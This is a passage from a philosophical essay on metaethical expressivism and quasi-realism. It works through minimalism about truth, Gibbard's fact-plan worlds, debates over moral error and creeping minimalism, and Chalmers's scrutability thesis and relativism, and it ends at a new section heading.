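Expressivists seem to have trouble calling normative claims true, because truth seems to involve a match between what somebody says and how the world is. Minimalists about truth deny that it involves such a match. McPherson (2022), in *Expressivism without Minimalism*, states their view with a schema: "S" is true just in case S. For example, "Cats are mammals" is true just in case cats are mammals, which is hard to deny. Correspondence theorists accept the schema too, but they explain it by saying that a sentence is true because it fits the feature of the world it describes. Minimalists think the schema needs no such explanation. Even if the schema gives the meaning of the word "true", minimalists must add that truth has no hidden nature, since "water" has a simple everyday meaning and still names a stuff with a hidden molecular structure. They can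 still explain why the word "true" is useful, since it lets someone who trusts Watson say "Everything Watson says is true" without repeating it all.

By the schema, "Cruelty is wrong" is true just in case cruelty is wrong. An expressivist who condemns cruelty already accepts that cruelty is wrong, so he may also accept that the sentence is true. He then expresses the same attitude again and takes on no belief about a moral reality. In Gibbard's model, "It is true that packing is the thing to do" holds at the same six of the eighteen fact-plan worlds as "Packing is the thing to do". An expressivist needs this use of "true" to say that Watson's argument is valid in the textbook sense.

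Minimalism also explains some facts about usage. "That's true" is a natural reply to "I ought to resist racism", but not to "Hooray for bears!" or "Shut the door!", although expressivists think none of the three expresses an ordinary belief. Minimalists can say that "true" is used with indicative sentences, and only the first is indicative.

Gibbard (2022), in *Reply to Commentators*, accepts minimalism with one addition. He says that calling a claim true is chiefly a matter of agreeing with it, but that a true claim must also fit a maximally specific way for things to be, so that a fully opinionated observer would either agree or disagree with it. Some sensible remarks fail this test. One person following a poker game may have good grounds for saying "If Pete called, he won", and another for saying "If Pete called, he didn't win", where both are ordinary English conditionals, not material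 ones. If Pete didn't call, an observer who knew everything would side with neither remark, so Gibbard counts neither as true. Normative claims pass the test, because anyone who had settled on a single fact-plan world would have a verdict on whether Holmes ought to pack.

### Wrong even if everyone approved

Critics often complain that expressivists make right and wrong depend on what people feel. If "wrong" expresses disapproval, it may seem that nothing would be wrong if nobody disapproved. Blackburn replies that "Cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it" is itself a moral judgment, which expresses the speaker's disapproval of cruelty even in a situation where everyone approves of it.

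Gibbard's model makes this answer exact. For simplicity, let an act be wrong if the hyperplan forbids it. Suppose there are two worlds, one in which most people disapprove of cruelty and one in which everyone approves of it. A hyperplan can forbid or permit cruelty in each, which gives four hyperplans. To evaluate "Cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it", we check whether the hyperplan forbids cruelty in the second world. Two of the four do. People's approval of cruelty is part of that world, not part of the hyperplan, and the hyperplan stays the same when we move from one world to the other.

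The complaint gets its force from changing both the facts and the plan at once, so that we ask what people who approve of cruelty would conclude by their own plans. They would conclude that cruelty is fine, and the expressivist can add that they would be mistaken. Someone who thinks that wrongness depends on approval accepts a different hyperplan, which forbids cruelty where people disapprove of it and permits it where they don't. That plan is repellent, and expressivism doesn't require anyone to adopt it.

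Gibbard's examples concern the planner's own tastes. He is certain that he must not torture anyone for amusement, even if he would find it amusing. He can also require himself to get up early for the case of being someone who is determined to stay in bed. His full account of "wrong" is a little more complicated than forbidding an act. Following Howard Nye, he holds that a person who thinks an act wrong is committed to thinking that he must feel obligated not to do it. A hyperplan then has to cover feelings as well as actions, but the treatment of approval is the same.

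A realist may find this unsatisfying, because she wanted to hear that the wrongness of cruelty doesn't depend on attitudes, and the expressivist has answered by expressing another attitude. His answer rebuts the charge that he must think cruelty acceptable wherever people accept it, but it doesn't give Schroeter and Schroeter the neutral account they asked for of why one hyperplan rather than another is correct.

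### Fundamental mistakes

If Watson can say that people who approve of cruelty are mistaken, he should also be able to wonder whether he is mistaken himself. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, describes the orthodox quasi-realist account of such doubts, which Blackburn developed. Someone who says "I believe this, but I might be wrong" worries that he would give up the belief if he improved in some way, such as by learning more, thinking more clearly or becoming more sympathetic. This explains his doubt without assuming a moral reality that he may have failed to detect.

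Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and Fundamental Moral Error*, accepts that this account explains many of our worries about moral error, but argues that it fails for fundamental error. Call a belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would make him give it up. A fundamental error is a stable belief that is false. Suppose Watson has a stable belief that eating meat is wrong, and Holmes has a stable belief that it isn't. The argument then goes like this:

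1. Watson thinks that Holmes is mistaken, because Holmes denies what Watson believes.
2. Holmes's belief is stable, so Watson has to admit that other people's stable beliefs can be false.
3. On Blackburn's account, Watson is mistaken only if some improvement would make him give up his own belief, and Watson judges by his own standards which changes are improvements.
4. Watson's belief is stable, so no such change exists. Watson can infer that he is not mistaken simply from the stability of his belief.

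Watson therefore has an a priori guarantee against fundamental error, derived from an account of what error is, that Holmes lacks. This seems objectionably smug. Watson could remove the asymmetry by allowing that Holmes's stable belief is also true, but he would then have to stop disagreeing with Holmes.

Blackburn replied in 2009 by distinguishing two principles. On the first, a belief of mine is true if nothing I could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. On the second, it is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it. Egan's charge requires the first to be a priori, and Blackburn does not accept that it is. The second may be a priori, but it applies equally to Holmes's beliefs, so it gives Watson no special protection. Watson can admit that he may be unable to recognise a real improvement.

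It isn't obvious that an expressivist can make sense of this admission. On the expressivist's view, to call a change an improvement is to favour it, and Watson cannot favour a particular change in which he sees nothing good. He can favour changes in general terms, for example by planning to defer to wiser and kinder people without knowing what they think about meat. But then he would regard coming to share their view as an improvement, so his belief was not stable. Egan's argument concerns the case in which no description of a better judge would move Watson. If Watson still says "I might be wrong", it is hard to see what plan or preference he expresses.

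This is a real gap in the quasi-realist account, though a less harmful one than the word "smug" suggests. Watson could use his guarantee only if he knew his belief was stable, and he cannot survey every change he would regard as an improvement. *Gibbardian Humility*, a 2014 paper, tries to ease Egan's worry in another way, by considering smugness as a vice, together with the corresponding virtue. A quasi-realist can value humility as much as anyone. Yet McPherson is right to list this kind of doubt among the ways normative judgments resemble ordinary beliefs. Many people think they could be wrong about fundamental matters in ways that no increase in their own coherence would correct.

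Gibbard regards himself as highly fallible, but not in every respect. On his account, saying that something might be so expresses more than negligible confidence in it. If he refuses to say that he might be wrong about torture for amusement, he is expressing a firm moral opinion, not deducing his infallibility from a theory of error.

### Innocent mistakes

Egan allows that a quasi-realist can find fundamental mistakes in other people. Daskal doubted in 2009 that Gibbard could always do this when the mistake is innocent. Most innocent mistakes come from false information. *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Kurth 2014) describes someone who plans a holiday at the shore because he has good reason to believe, falsely, that workers have cleared up last year's hurricane damage. His plan makes sense, although it is a mistake. Gibbard wants to allow that a plan can be both sensible and mistaken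 even when nobody has any facts wrong.

In his example, Socrates is in prison, choosing between drinking hemlock and escaping from Athens. His wife Xanthippe considers what to do if she is Socrates. She trusts the judgment she would reach herself after vivid and calm reflection, and concludes that the thing to do is to flee. She then considers what to *plan* to do if she is Socrates. It makes sense for Socrates to trust the judgment he would reach after such reflection, which is to drink the hemlock. So she thinks that Socrates was right to plan to drink it and wrong to drink it.

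Daskal objects that Xanthippe has no good reason to trust one adviser about what to plan and another about what to do. Any reason to defer to the idealised Socrates on the first question is an equally good reason to defer to him on the second. And if planning is a commitment to act, she commits herself to both fleeing and drinking in the same situation.

Kurth accepts this objection when Xanthippe doubts her own judgment about what to do as Socrates, since she then needs an adviser and should use the same one for both questions. But if she is confident, she can set her conclusion aside and ask what to plan for the case in which she had lost that confidence. Her answer is a contingency plan, like a plan for what to do after winning a lottery, and it doesn't conflict with her decision to flee. This reply shows that Xanthippe is coherent, but it may not capture the credit she wanted to give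 Socrates, because her approval of his plan now depends on a loss of confidence she hasn't had.

Daskal's other example is Mortis, a psychopath who prefers to murder and trusts only the advice of an idealised, equally murderous version of himself. Anyone who plans for the case of being Mortis takes on his whole mental constitution. Daskal argues that the planner must therefore conclude that murder is both the thing to do and the thing to plan, and that Gibbard therefore cannot call Mortis mistaken. Kurth grants this about murder but holds that we can still judge Mortis to be mistaken.

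Gibbard has reason not to grant even that. Someone can plan for the case of being Mortis without planning as Mortis would. If he can require himself to get up for the case of being a person determined to stay in bed, he can require himself not to kill for the case of being a person who loves killing. Mortis could also apply such a plan, since he can tell when he is about to kill somebody, but he doesn't want to follow it.

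This explains why Mortis is mistaken but not why his mistake is innocent. Perhaps calling it innocent expresses a plan not to blame him, in line with Gibbard's earlier account of morality. Daskal argues that this account does not capture the partial endorsement he has in mind. But Mortis's decision probably does not deserve even partial endorsement. We can excuse him because he cannot see what is wrong with murder, without thinking that his plan to murder made sense.

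### Creeping minimalism

A quasi-realist can now say, as realists do, that cruelty is wrong, that this is true, that it would be true whatever anyone felt about it, and that people can be mistaken about it. Minimalists also hold that it is a fact that P just in case P, and that something has the property of being F just in case it is F. They may treat belief similarly, so that sincerely asserting any indicative sentence is enough to express a belief. Expressivists could then no longer define their view by denying that normative judgments are beliefs. If minimalism applies to all the words that realists use to state their view, it is unclear what a quasi-realist still disagrees with them about. James Dreier named this problem "creeping minimalism" in 2004.

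According to McPherson, expressivism is attractive partly because it promises to explain why normative judgments are so closely connected to action, and how people who apply "ought" to very different things can still disagree. It also seems to do without mysterious non-natural properties and a special way of knowing about them. If quasi-realism turned out to be the same view as realism about non-natural properties, it could not have these advantages over that realism.

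Dreier's solution, as McPherson presents it, is to compare how realists and expressivists explain what it is to make a normative judgment. Suppose Holmes thinks that he ought to pack. A realist will say that Holmes represents packing as having some normative property, so her explanation mentions that property. An expressivist will say that having this thought is just being in a state with a certain role in guiding action. Gibbard described the strategy in 2003 as explaining belief in normative facts "without helping ourselves to normative facts at the outset". Once expressivists have given that explanation, they may talk about normative facts as everyone else does.

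Blackburn had already drawn the distinction in terms of explanation. According to Wright's *Misunderstandings Made Manifest* (1989), Blackburn holds that a realist thinks we need a genuine order of objective facts to explain some aspect of our practice, while a quasi-realist thinks we can explain all of it without one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* likewise says that the quasi-realist denies that moral facts are explanatory.

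That last formulation is too broad for Gibbard, who lets people cite the badness of a regime like slavery as a cause. He reads such a claim as a long disjunction, with one clause for each feature, such as harshness or laxity, that might have both made the regime bad and provoked a revolution. Expressivists can therefore readily accept moral explanations too, so the two sides must differ over one kind of explanation, that of what it is to have a normative thought.

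With this restriction, Dreier's solution separates quasi-realism from realism, but quasi-realists still face some of the same questions as realists. Someone who speaks of normative properties may have to explain why they supervene on the facts and why his judgments about them are reliable. Gibbard explains supervenience by appeal to the nature of plans. He can defend the reliability of his judgments only as a planner, by giving his reasons for thinking that people like him judge well.

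### McPherson's expressivism without minimalism

McPherson thinks that expressivists should avoid minimalism because it is a controversial theory of truth, and an expressivist who adopts it has to defend both views. If someone gave each view a probability of one half and treated them as independent, the combination would have a probability of one quarter. McPherson admits that this calculation is crude, since the same evidence may support both views.

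One difficulty for minimalism is the sentence "This sentence is not true". The schema implies that it is true if and only if it is not true. Many philosophers respond by restricting the schema, and if they are right, there is more to understanding truth than accepting the schema.

McPherson also doubts that minimalism captures what people mean when they call normative claims true. He adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper fills his cart to match his list while a detective writes a list to match what is in the cart. Ordinary beliefs function like the detective's list, while expressivists think normative judgments function like the shopper's. McPherson introduces a new truth predicate, which we can call "detective-true". A sentence is detective-true if it represents something as being so, in the way the detective's list does, and it is so. On an expressivist view, no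 normative sentence is detective-true. But McPherson conjectures that many people, once they understood the term, would apply it to normative claims and say that this is what they had meant by "true" all along.

If people take truth to be a match with the world, as McPherson conjectures, a minimalist can defend what they say while misdescribing what they think. McPherson compares this to a theory of the word "God" that accounts for all the sentences believers accept but not for their belief in a supernatural being. His evidence is indirect. People find it natural to say that "Cats are mammals" is true *because* cats are mammals, as one would expect if the conjecture were right.

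McPherson suggests that normative sentences may not be true or false at all, and he explains why people think they are. People need to reason about what to do and track what follows from what, so they put normative judgments into the indicative form already used for factual claims. Among factual sentences, that form correlates closely with being true or false. Children therefore learn a simple rule that allows "true" with every indicative sentence. McPherson thinks this rule overgeneralises, and that it goes wrong with "Cruelty is wrong" as it does with "This sentence is not true". He adds that people are more reluctant to speak of normative "facts" than of normative truths. If "fact" were as undemanding as minimalists claim, it would be puzzling that students in introductory courses argue about whether morality is a matter of fact.

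The drawback of this proposal is that an expressivist would have to condemn cruelty while denying that it is true that cruelty is wrong. McPherson explains why the denial sounds odd as a matter of usage. He thinks one could extend his explanation to the complaint that the denial also offends common sense, but he doesn't work out how.

In his reply, Gibbard concedes that he was mistaken to extend minimalism to "fact", as he had for a time. The word belongs to contrasts such as that between a newspaper's news pages and its opinion page, and calling a normative claim a fact can come across as "rhetorical bludgeoning". He keeps "true", because the logic of normative claims is the same as it would be if they represented something. This seems the better course, because it gives up the word that ordinary speakers already hesitate over without requiring anyone to deny that it is true that cruelty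 is wrong. If McPherson's conjecture is correct, many people have a false theory about the truth of their moral judgments, but they can give it up and still condemn cruelty.

### Price's global expressivism

Gibbard's position depends on a contrast between normative talk and at least some other talk. He rejects what the philosopher Huw Price calls representationalism about the normative. A representationalist about some area of talk holds that a uniform relation between the talk and its subject matter is crucial to explaining how the talk works. This is plausible for "The cat is on the mat", since the cat's position seems to help explain what it is to believe that the cat is there. Price rejects representationalism in general. As a global expressivist, he thinks we should explain talk about cats, as well as talk about cruelty, by what people use it to do.

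Minimalists have some reason to follow him. If "true", "fact" and "represents" explain nothing in any domain, they cannot distinguish factual sentences from normative ones. But *Minimalism and quasi-realism* points out that Blackburn's metaphor of projecting attitudes onto the world makes sense only as a claim about some of our talk, in contrast with talk that isn't projection.

Global expressivism threatens the fact-plan worlds in the same way. Gibbard puts Moriarty's movements in the factual half of the pair and what to do about them in the planning half. If an expressivist account is right for both, we need a new reason for dividing them.

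Gibbard answers that representationalism works for matters such as the layout of the medium-sized objects around us, but fails for good and bad. He admits he has doubts about this and about where other subjects belong. But his logic doesn't depend on the answer. In it, "Packing is the thing to do" is plan-laden and "Moriarty is coming" is factual because only the first varies with the hyperplan, whether or not the second represents anything. The two judgments also guide action differently, since a belief that Moriarty is coming may lead one man to pack and another to load his revolver.

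Price's view would make more difference to quasi-realism than to the formal model. A global expressivist could no longer say that the factual half of the pair describes reality while the plan half expresses an attitude. Dreier's solution would still separate expressivists from realists, because the two sides would still explain judgments differently. But that difference would apply to beliefs about cats as much as to beliefs about cruelty.

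### Williamson's cheap realism

Timothy Williamson denies the same contrast from the realist side. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), he argues that we should by default treat normative language, knowledge and properties like any others, and that anyone who wants a special theory for them bears the burden of proof. He defends this realism at greater length in *Good as Usual* (2025). Part of his case is that natural languages freely mix all kinds of words. "Four good nurses helped" combines a number word, a normative word and a descriptive one, and a theory of meaning has to explain how the sentence gets its meaning from these parts. The best-developed theories assign each sentence a function from possible worlds to truth values.

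Williamson takes from this framework an account of properties on which every predicate, however complicated, corresponds to a property. Predicates that necessarily apply to the same things pick out the same property. He treats states of affairs in the same way. Suppose torturing for fun is necessarily wrong. Its being wrong then obtains in every possible world, as does 7's being prime, so he concludes that they are the same state of affairs, which he calls "strange, but true". He thinks that the normative and the non-normative differ in how we think and speak, not in the things we speak about. On this view there are plenty of normative properties and mind-independent normative truths, and they require no special metaphysics.

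Gibbard can accept much of this. He too treats properties that necessarily belong to the same things as the same property, and he argued that "ought" picks out a natural property. But in his model, "Packing is the thing to do" determines a function from worlds to truth values only relative to a hyperplan. Williamson allows that sentences may have truth values relative to parameters besides worlds and times, so his general semantics leaves room for hyperplans. He also says that only expressivists with a worked-out compositional theory have any credibility, and Yalcin's version of the model is such a theory. Williamson's semantics leads to realism only on the assumption that normative sentences don't need the extra parameter, which expressivists dispute.

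In comments on *Good as Usual* for the American Philosophical Association's 2026 Eastern Division meeting, Clarke-Doane agrees that realism takes little to establish but argues that it is not enough for practical purposes. A concept called ought-twin could resemble "ought" but apply to different acts. If we ought to kill one person to save five, and ought-twin not to, someone could know both facts and still have to choose which concept to follow. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't help, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do.

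A realist might reply that "ought" picks out a more natural property than its twin, one that follows a real division in the world. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund, in which one community's word "tasty" picks out a more natural property than another's because the first community likes food containing a certain chemical element. That would not show that the first community had better taste. Alternatively, a realist might say that knowing what one ought to do just is having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if settling is a factual relation, there is also settling-twin, and the same problem arises. If settling is a practical commitment, the realist has conceded that something other than factual knowledge answers the question of what to do.

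Williamson could accept all this and deny that it is an objection, since he set out to defend normative truths and our knowledge of them, and knowledge of any kind differs from an intention. Clarke-Doane says the problem is not a failure of Williamson's view in particular. But he notes that Williamson emphasises the connection between normative conclusions and action, and many realists have wanted normative facts to settle deliberation.

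The exchange shows a difference between realists and quasi-realists that survives even if the terms "true", "property" and "mind-independent" carry little metaphysical commitment. If being worth wanting is a property like any other, one can ask why anybody should pursue the things that have it. Gibbard thinks this general question is empty, because the concept of being worth wanting gets its nature from its role in thinking what to do. Similarly, Watson cannot conclude that packing is the thing to do if he is Holmes and then wonder whether to follow that conclusion or its twin, because he would only be reopening the question of whether to pack. For a realist such as Williamson, knowing that packing has the property that "ought" picks out is different from deciding to pack.

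## Chalmers's scrutability thesis and the expressivist answer, from 2010

Chalmers's ideal reasoner only has to know things, not decide what to do, so "Holmes ought to pack" threatens the scrutability thesis only if it is true and the facts do not imply it. *Hard Cases* (Chalmers 2010), the fifth of his John Locke lectures at Oxford, covered normativity alongside mathematics, ontology and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about things). He discussed moral truths in a draft of the same year and again in the 2012 book. He did not want to defend a particular theory of morality, so he argued that no plausible one threatens scrutability.

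The blog post *Getting Moral Truths from Non-Moral Truths* (2010) quotes the draft's main worry, that two ideal reasoners might agree on every non-moral truth and still disagree about a moral claim. The claim would then not follow from what they agree on. Chalmers does not think it obvious whether this can happen, because every apparent case might instead involve a hidden disagreement about the facts, a lapse in reasoning, or two people using a word in different senses. He therefore asks what would follow if it did happen.

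### Five views of moral truth

One natural response to such a disagreement is anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths, so neither party is correct. If that is right, the ideal reasoner has no moral truths to derive, and the disagreement doesn't threaten the scrutability thesis.

Another is relativism, on which a moral claim is true if it is true by an appropriate standard, either the speaker's or that of someone assessing the claim. Chalmers points out in the draft that anyone who judges by that standard will also judge that the non-moral truths imply the claim. Hunt (2020), in *Unscrutable Morality*, reports the book's argument slightly differently, as claiming that moral truths are scrutable from social truths about the speaker's standards. An anthropologist with no moral opinions could use Hunt's version by finding out what Watson's standards are and working out what they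 imply, whereas the draft's version requires the reasoner to judge by the standard herself.

Some realists think "right" works as "water" did before chemistry, picking out a natural property that people have yet to identify. On Chalmers's account of this view, the ideal reasoner needs to learn which property regulates people's positive moral responses. For example, if people approve of acts because those acts keep someone safe, she can see that packing keeps Holmes safe and conclude that he ought to pack. Schroeter and Schroeter's characters Andy and Greta are also a difficulty for this view. One plans to clap hands and the other to count grass, and different properties regulate their approval. Either they are not disagreeing about what to do, or something else fixes what their words pick out.

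According to sensibility theories, people learn moral truths through their emotional responses. Hunt traces these theories to Hume and Adam Smith and counts John McDowell among their modern defenders. Chalmers replies that the ideal reasoner would then need "a big heart as well as a big brain".

Hunt doubts that this is enough. Suppose the reasoner uses the Cosmoscope to experience what it was like to be Vlad the Impaler. If she feels horror, as a good-hearted person would, she is not experiencing what Vlad experienced, and she never learns what it is like to repent of having enjoyed cruelty. If she has only Vlad's feelings, she lacks the good responses that were supposed to reveal moral truths. She could keep her own point of view and imagine other people's feelings, but then she might admire a man's righteous indignation without feeling indignant herself. Hunt also argues that nobody could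 have every morally revealing emotion. A person cannot feel afraid and safe at once, and she cannot have all the emotions in turn because some experiences permanently change the person who has them.

These arguments count against the claim that one reasoner could know *every* moral truth on a sensibility theory. Hunt allows that a community might collectively know them all. The arguments matter less in Holmes's case, where the reader wants to know only whether he ought to pack. The difficulty there is that the reader needs the *right* sensibility. One reader fears for Holmes when he hesitates, while another despises him for thinking of running away. PQTI fully describes both reactions but doesn't specify which is right, and on Gibbard's view, calling one of them right expresses a plan for how to feel.

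Hardline moral realism is the view Chalmers finds most obviously incompatible with his thesis. It holds that some moral truths would remain unknowable even to someone who knew all the non-moral truths and reflected ideally. He finds it unattractive because the best reason to be a moral realist is that we seem to know some moral truths. Without that knowledge, he thinks, anti-realism would be more natural.

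This is a fair reply to someone who believes in unknowable moral truths. But a more moderate realist can say that we know moral truths on the basis of other moral truths, and that non-moral truths alone would not be enough. Chalmers's slides on concepts and scrutability list three ways to handle hard cases: treat the disputed claims as having no determinate truth value, idealise further what reasoners can know a priori, or expand the base. Chalmers could accommodate the moderate realist by adding some normative truths to the base, from which the ideal reasoner could derive the rest. The thesis would survive, but it would no longer imply that facts alone settle what Holmes ought to do.

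### Three claims that cannot all be true

An undated set of slides by Chalmers, in *Moral Relativism and Conceptual Analysis*, treats relativism in more detail. It starts from three claims that are jointly inconsistent:

1. Fundamental truths, such as those in PQTI, entail all truths a priori.
2. Fundamental truths entail no moral truths a priori.
3. There are moral truths.

The second claim is about nontrivial moral truths, since "Murder is wrong or it isn't" follows from anything. Chalmers supports it with two intuitions. The first is that two fully informed people with sufficiently different values could disagree about morality without either being irrational from a God's-eye point of view. The second is that such disagreements are genuine, as long as the moral words they use play a similar role in guiding action. Without the second intuition, someone could explain the disagreement away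 by saying that the two people have different concepts of wrongness.

If the first two claims are true, there are no nontrivial moral truths. But murder is wrong, so it seems true that murder is wrong. Chalmers lists noncognitivism and error theory as possible responses, with a question mark, but develops relativism instead.

On his relativist proposal, "Murder is wrong" expresses the same proposition whoever says it, but it is true or false only relative to a standard. A standard is a set of values grounded in a person's or community's most fundamental commitments, perhaps as they would be after ideal reflection. If the proposition is true by my standard and false by yours, we still disagree, because I assert what you deny. I am not merely saying that murder is wrong by my standard, which you could accept.

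Relativism about "wrong" makes "true" relative too, because murder is wrong if and only if "Murder is wrong" is true. Chalmers then considers someone with different values who believes, on reflection, that murder is fine. By our standard that belief is false. We could still call it justified a priori, or we could deny that it is justified. Denying that it is justified preserves the link between a priori justification and truth, but it makes justification relative to standards, because by the other person's standard the belief is both true and justified. Chalmers treats "a priori" and "rational" as relative in the same way.

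Once "a priori" is relative, I can say that fundamental truths entail a priori that murder is wrong, and that a fully informed person who thinks otherwise is not ideally rational. That seems to throw away the intuition behind the second claim. Chalmers recovers it by defining absolute notions alongside the relative ones. A claim is absolutely true if it is true by every standard, and it is absolutely a priori if it is a priori by every standard. Which of the three claims is false depends on which notions one uses:

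| Reading of "truth" | Reading of "a priori" | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| relative | relative | Fundamental truths entail no moral truths |
| relative | absolute | Fundamental truths entail all truths |
| absolute | absolute | There are moral truths |

Chalmers makes all three claims true by mixing the readings: fundamental truths entail all truths a priori, there are moral truths, and fundamental truths do not entail any moral truths *absolutely* a priori.

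The drawback is that whether somebody counts as ideally rational now depends on whether she shares my values. Chalmers acknowledges that moral relativism may well lead to relativism about knowledge and justification. He also suggests that the relative notion may fit our word "good" better than it fits "rational". That would help explain why people hesitate to call a well-informed egoist irrational even when they think him bad. It would also mean that his consistent version of the triad uses "a priori" in a sense that ordinary speakers may not share.

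### Nine hyperplans and one world

In Gibbard's model, once the Cosmoscope shows that Moriarty is on his way, one world is left, along with all nine hyperplans. Three hyperplans require Holmes to pack (h1, h2 and h3), three require him to stay (h4, h5 and h6) and three permit either (h7, h8 and h9).

A claim about what Holmes may do in this world can be true or false on each of these three verdicts, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such claims. Gibbard calls an act "okay" if a plan permits it.

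| Claim about Holmes's choice | Hyperplans on which it is true |
|---|---|
| At least one act is okay | 9 |
| Packing is okay | 6 |
| Staying is okay | 6 |
| Exactly one act is okay | 6 |
| Packing is the thing to do | 3 |
| Staying is the thing to do | 3 |
| Both acts are okay | 3 |
| Neither act is okay | 0 |

The facts settle only the claims in the first and last rows, and those are settled in any world because every hyperplan permits at least one option. More facts would not settle the other six, because the world in each pair is already complete.

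Chalmers's glossary defines a description as epistemically complete if it is not ruled out a priori and leaves no further claim open. A description leaves a claim open if it is compatible with both the claim and its negation. Chalmers hopes that PQTI is complete in this sense. In the model, "Moriarty is coming" gives all the facts but is compatible with both "Packing is the thing to do" and its negation, so it is not complete, and only a whole fact-plan world is.

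Adding a hyperplan to the base would not help a reasoner derive from the facts what to do if she is Holmes. She could derive everything from PQTI and the right hyperplan, but a hyperplan is a plan, which she may adopt or reject. If she asks which of the nine hyperplans belongs in the base, she is already asking what to do if she is Holmes.

The glossary also defines a test for verbal disputes. Roughly, a sentence passes if any dispute about it between competent speakers who agree on the base truths is merely verbal. If Gibbard is right, "Holmes ought to pack" fails, because Watson and Holmes can agree on all the facts, understand each other perfectly, and still disagree about what to do.

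### Two readings of "the facts imply that Holmes ought to pack"

Chalmers's treatment of anti-realism works for Ayer, who thought there were no moral truths, but not for a quasi-realist. If Watson thinks Holmes ought to pack, he can also say that it is *true* that Holmes ought to pack. If the facts do not imply this truth, the scrutability thesis has a counterexample.

A quasi-realist can answer by distinguishing two senses of "imply". This answer extends Gibbard's model and has a similar structure to Chalmers's treatment of relativism. Let F be the complete description of the world in which Moriarty is coming, and M be "Packing is the thing to do". Both senses concern the material conditional "If F, then M".

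- From within a hyperplan h, the facts imply M if the conditional holds at every fact-plan world that contains h.
- Neutrally between plans, the facts imply M if the conditional holds at every fact-plan world.

In the packing example, the conditional holds at 12 of the 18 fact-plan worlds, so the facts do not neutrally imply that packing is the thing to do. But it holds at both fact-plan worlds that contain h1, because h1 requires packing if Moriarty is coming, and F is false if he isn't. The same is true of h2 and h3. Someone who accepts one of these hyperplans can therefore say that the facts imply that Holmes ought to pack, while someone who accepts h5 can say just as sincerely that they imply he ought to stay.

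From within a plan, the facts imply *every* truth, including every normative one. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that S is true at the fact-plan world made up of the actual world and the hyperplan h.
2. At the actual world, S is true on h, so "If F, then S" is true.
3. At every other world F is false, because it describes only the actual world completely. So "If F, then S" is true there too.
4. So "If F, then S" holds at every fact-plan world that contains h.

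This proof works for any hyperplan. Zeus can use it to show that the facts imply one should seek glory, and a man who permits cruelty can use it to show that they imply cruelty is okay. It therefore gives nobody a reason to prefer one plan to another.

It even applies to people who have not made up their minds. Suppose Watson learns that Moriarty is *not* coming and is still undecided between h1, which then requires packing, h2, which requires staying, and h3, which permits both. On each of the three, the facts imply an answer to whether Holmes ought to pack. Watson can therefore say "The facts settle whether Holmes ought to pack" without knowing which answer they settle on. Looking at the Cosmoscope won't tell him, because he already knows the facts and still has to decide between h1, h2 and h3.

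One may object that Chalmers's "a priori" concerns justification and so does not mean "true at every world on my plan". But Gibbard counts judgments about justification as normative, and he would explain them as plans for what to believe. Watson can plan to accept "If F, then M" whatever his experience, and hold that an ideal reasoner would accept it too. Chalmers says in his slides on concepts that the scrutability thesis relies on "a normative idealization". If Chalmers is right about that and Gibbard is right about normative judgments, the claim that all truths are scrutable is itself plan-laden. Chalmers need not accept this, because he could be a realist about justification.

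Only the neutral reading matters to someone who knows all the facts and wants to work out from them what Holmes ought to do. She learns from the other reading only that, once she has decided, she can say that the facts implied her answer.

It does help explain why people so often argue about what to do by pointing to facts. Replying to Yalcin, Gibbard discusses a case in which Holmes thinks he ought to pack, learns that it is too late to catch the train, and concludes that he needn't. Holmes has found out which situation he is in, but his plans for each situation are the same as before. When people share the relevant plans, as Watson and Holmes usually do, one new fact may end the argument, and it can look as if the fact settled the matter by itself.

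A quasi-realist should therefore accept the scrutability thesis from within a plan and reject it on the neutral reading, unless the thesis is restricted to factual truths. That restriction would change little for Chalmers in other areas, such as chemistry or history. But he could no longer say that if there are no realist moral truths, his thesis has no exceptions.

### How expressivism differs from relativism

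If hyperplans replace Chalmers's standards, his relativism and Gibbard's model look almost the same. Both assign truth values relative to a world and a second item that reflects someone's values, and both allow a sentence to follow from the facts given some values but not others. Charlow similarly worries that some of Gibbard's optional commitments make Gibbard's view hard to tell apart from a nuanced form of subjectivism.

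A relativist takes Watson's judgment that Holmes ought to pack to be a belief in a proposition whose truth depends on a standard, while Gibbard takes it to be a plan. Both views can explain why such judgments tend to motivate people. Chalmers says that moral judgments reflect a person's values, which in turn reflect attitudes that motivate her. He has to connect a belief to these attitudes, whereas Gibbard starts with a state of mind that already guides action.

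They also seem to differ over scrutability itself. On Chalmers's proposal, each person has a standard, perhaps idealised, that is grounded in her commitments. These commitments are part of her psychology, so an ideal reasoner who knew PQTI should be able to work out what they are and what is true relative to them. PQTI also includes the truth about which person she is, so it would settle, for each person, whether "Holmes ought to pack" is true by her own standard.

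Suppose the Cosmoscope shows Watson that, after ideal reflection, he would value courage above everything and condemn Holmes for leaving. If Watson's idealised values are his standard, "Packing is the thing to do" is false by that standard, and he should apparently give up his opinion. An expressivist would regard what Watson would value after reflection as one more fact about him. He may plan to defer to his reflective self, as Xanthippe did when she considered what to do if she were Socrates. But he can also refuse, and he would have good reason to if the Cosmoscope showed that reflection would make him cruel.

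A relativist can reply that people judge *by* their standards and do not reason from premises about them. Chalmers similarly holds that we use standards to assess a proposition, but that they are not part of it. The relativist may add that Watson's standard consists of his present values, which he expresses when he makes a moral judgment. This reply avoids the odd result about reflection, but it leaves very little difference between relativism and expressivism, since the relativist would then be using "belief" for what the expressivist calls a plan.

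The theories also treat disagreement differently. If Watson says that packing is the thing to do and Holmes denies it, Chalmers counts this as genuine disagreement because one asserts and the other denies the same proposition. Yet each man can recognise that the proposition is true by his own standard and false by the other's, which leaves it unclear what they are arguing about. For Gibbard, they are arguing about whether to pack. He takes disagreement in plan as basic, so he does not fully explain it either, but he locates the dispute in something both men care about. A relativist can borrow this answer by requiring, as Chalmers does, that the disputed words play a similar practical role. The practical role, rather than the shared proposition, then seems to make the disagreement worth having.

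### Whether ideal planners would agree

The neutral reading would give a different result if ideal rationality excluded most of the hyperplans. If a perfectly rational planner could accept only one of the nine, an ideal reasoner could work out what Holmes ought to do.

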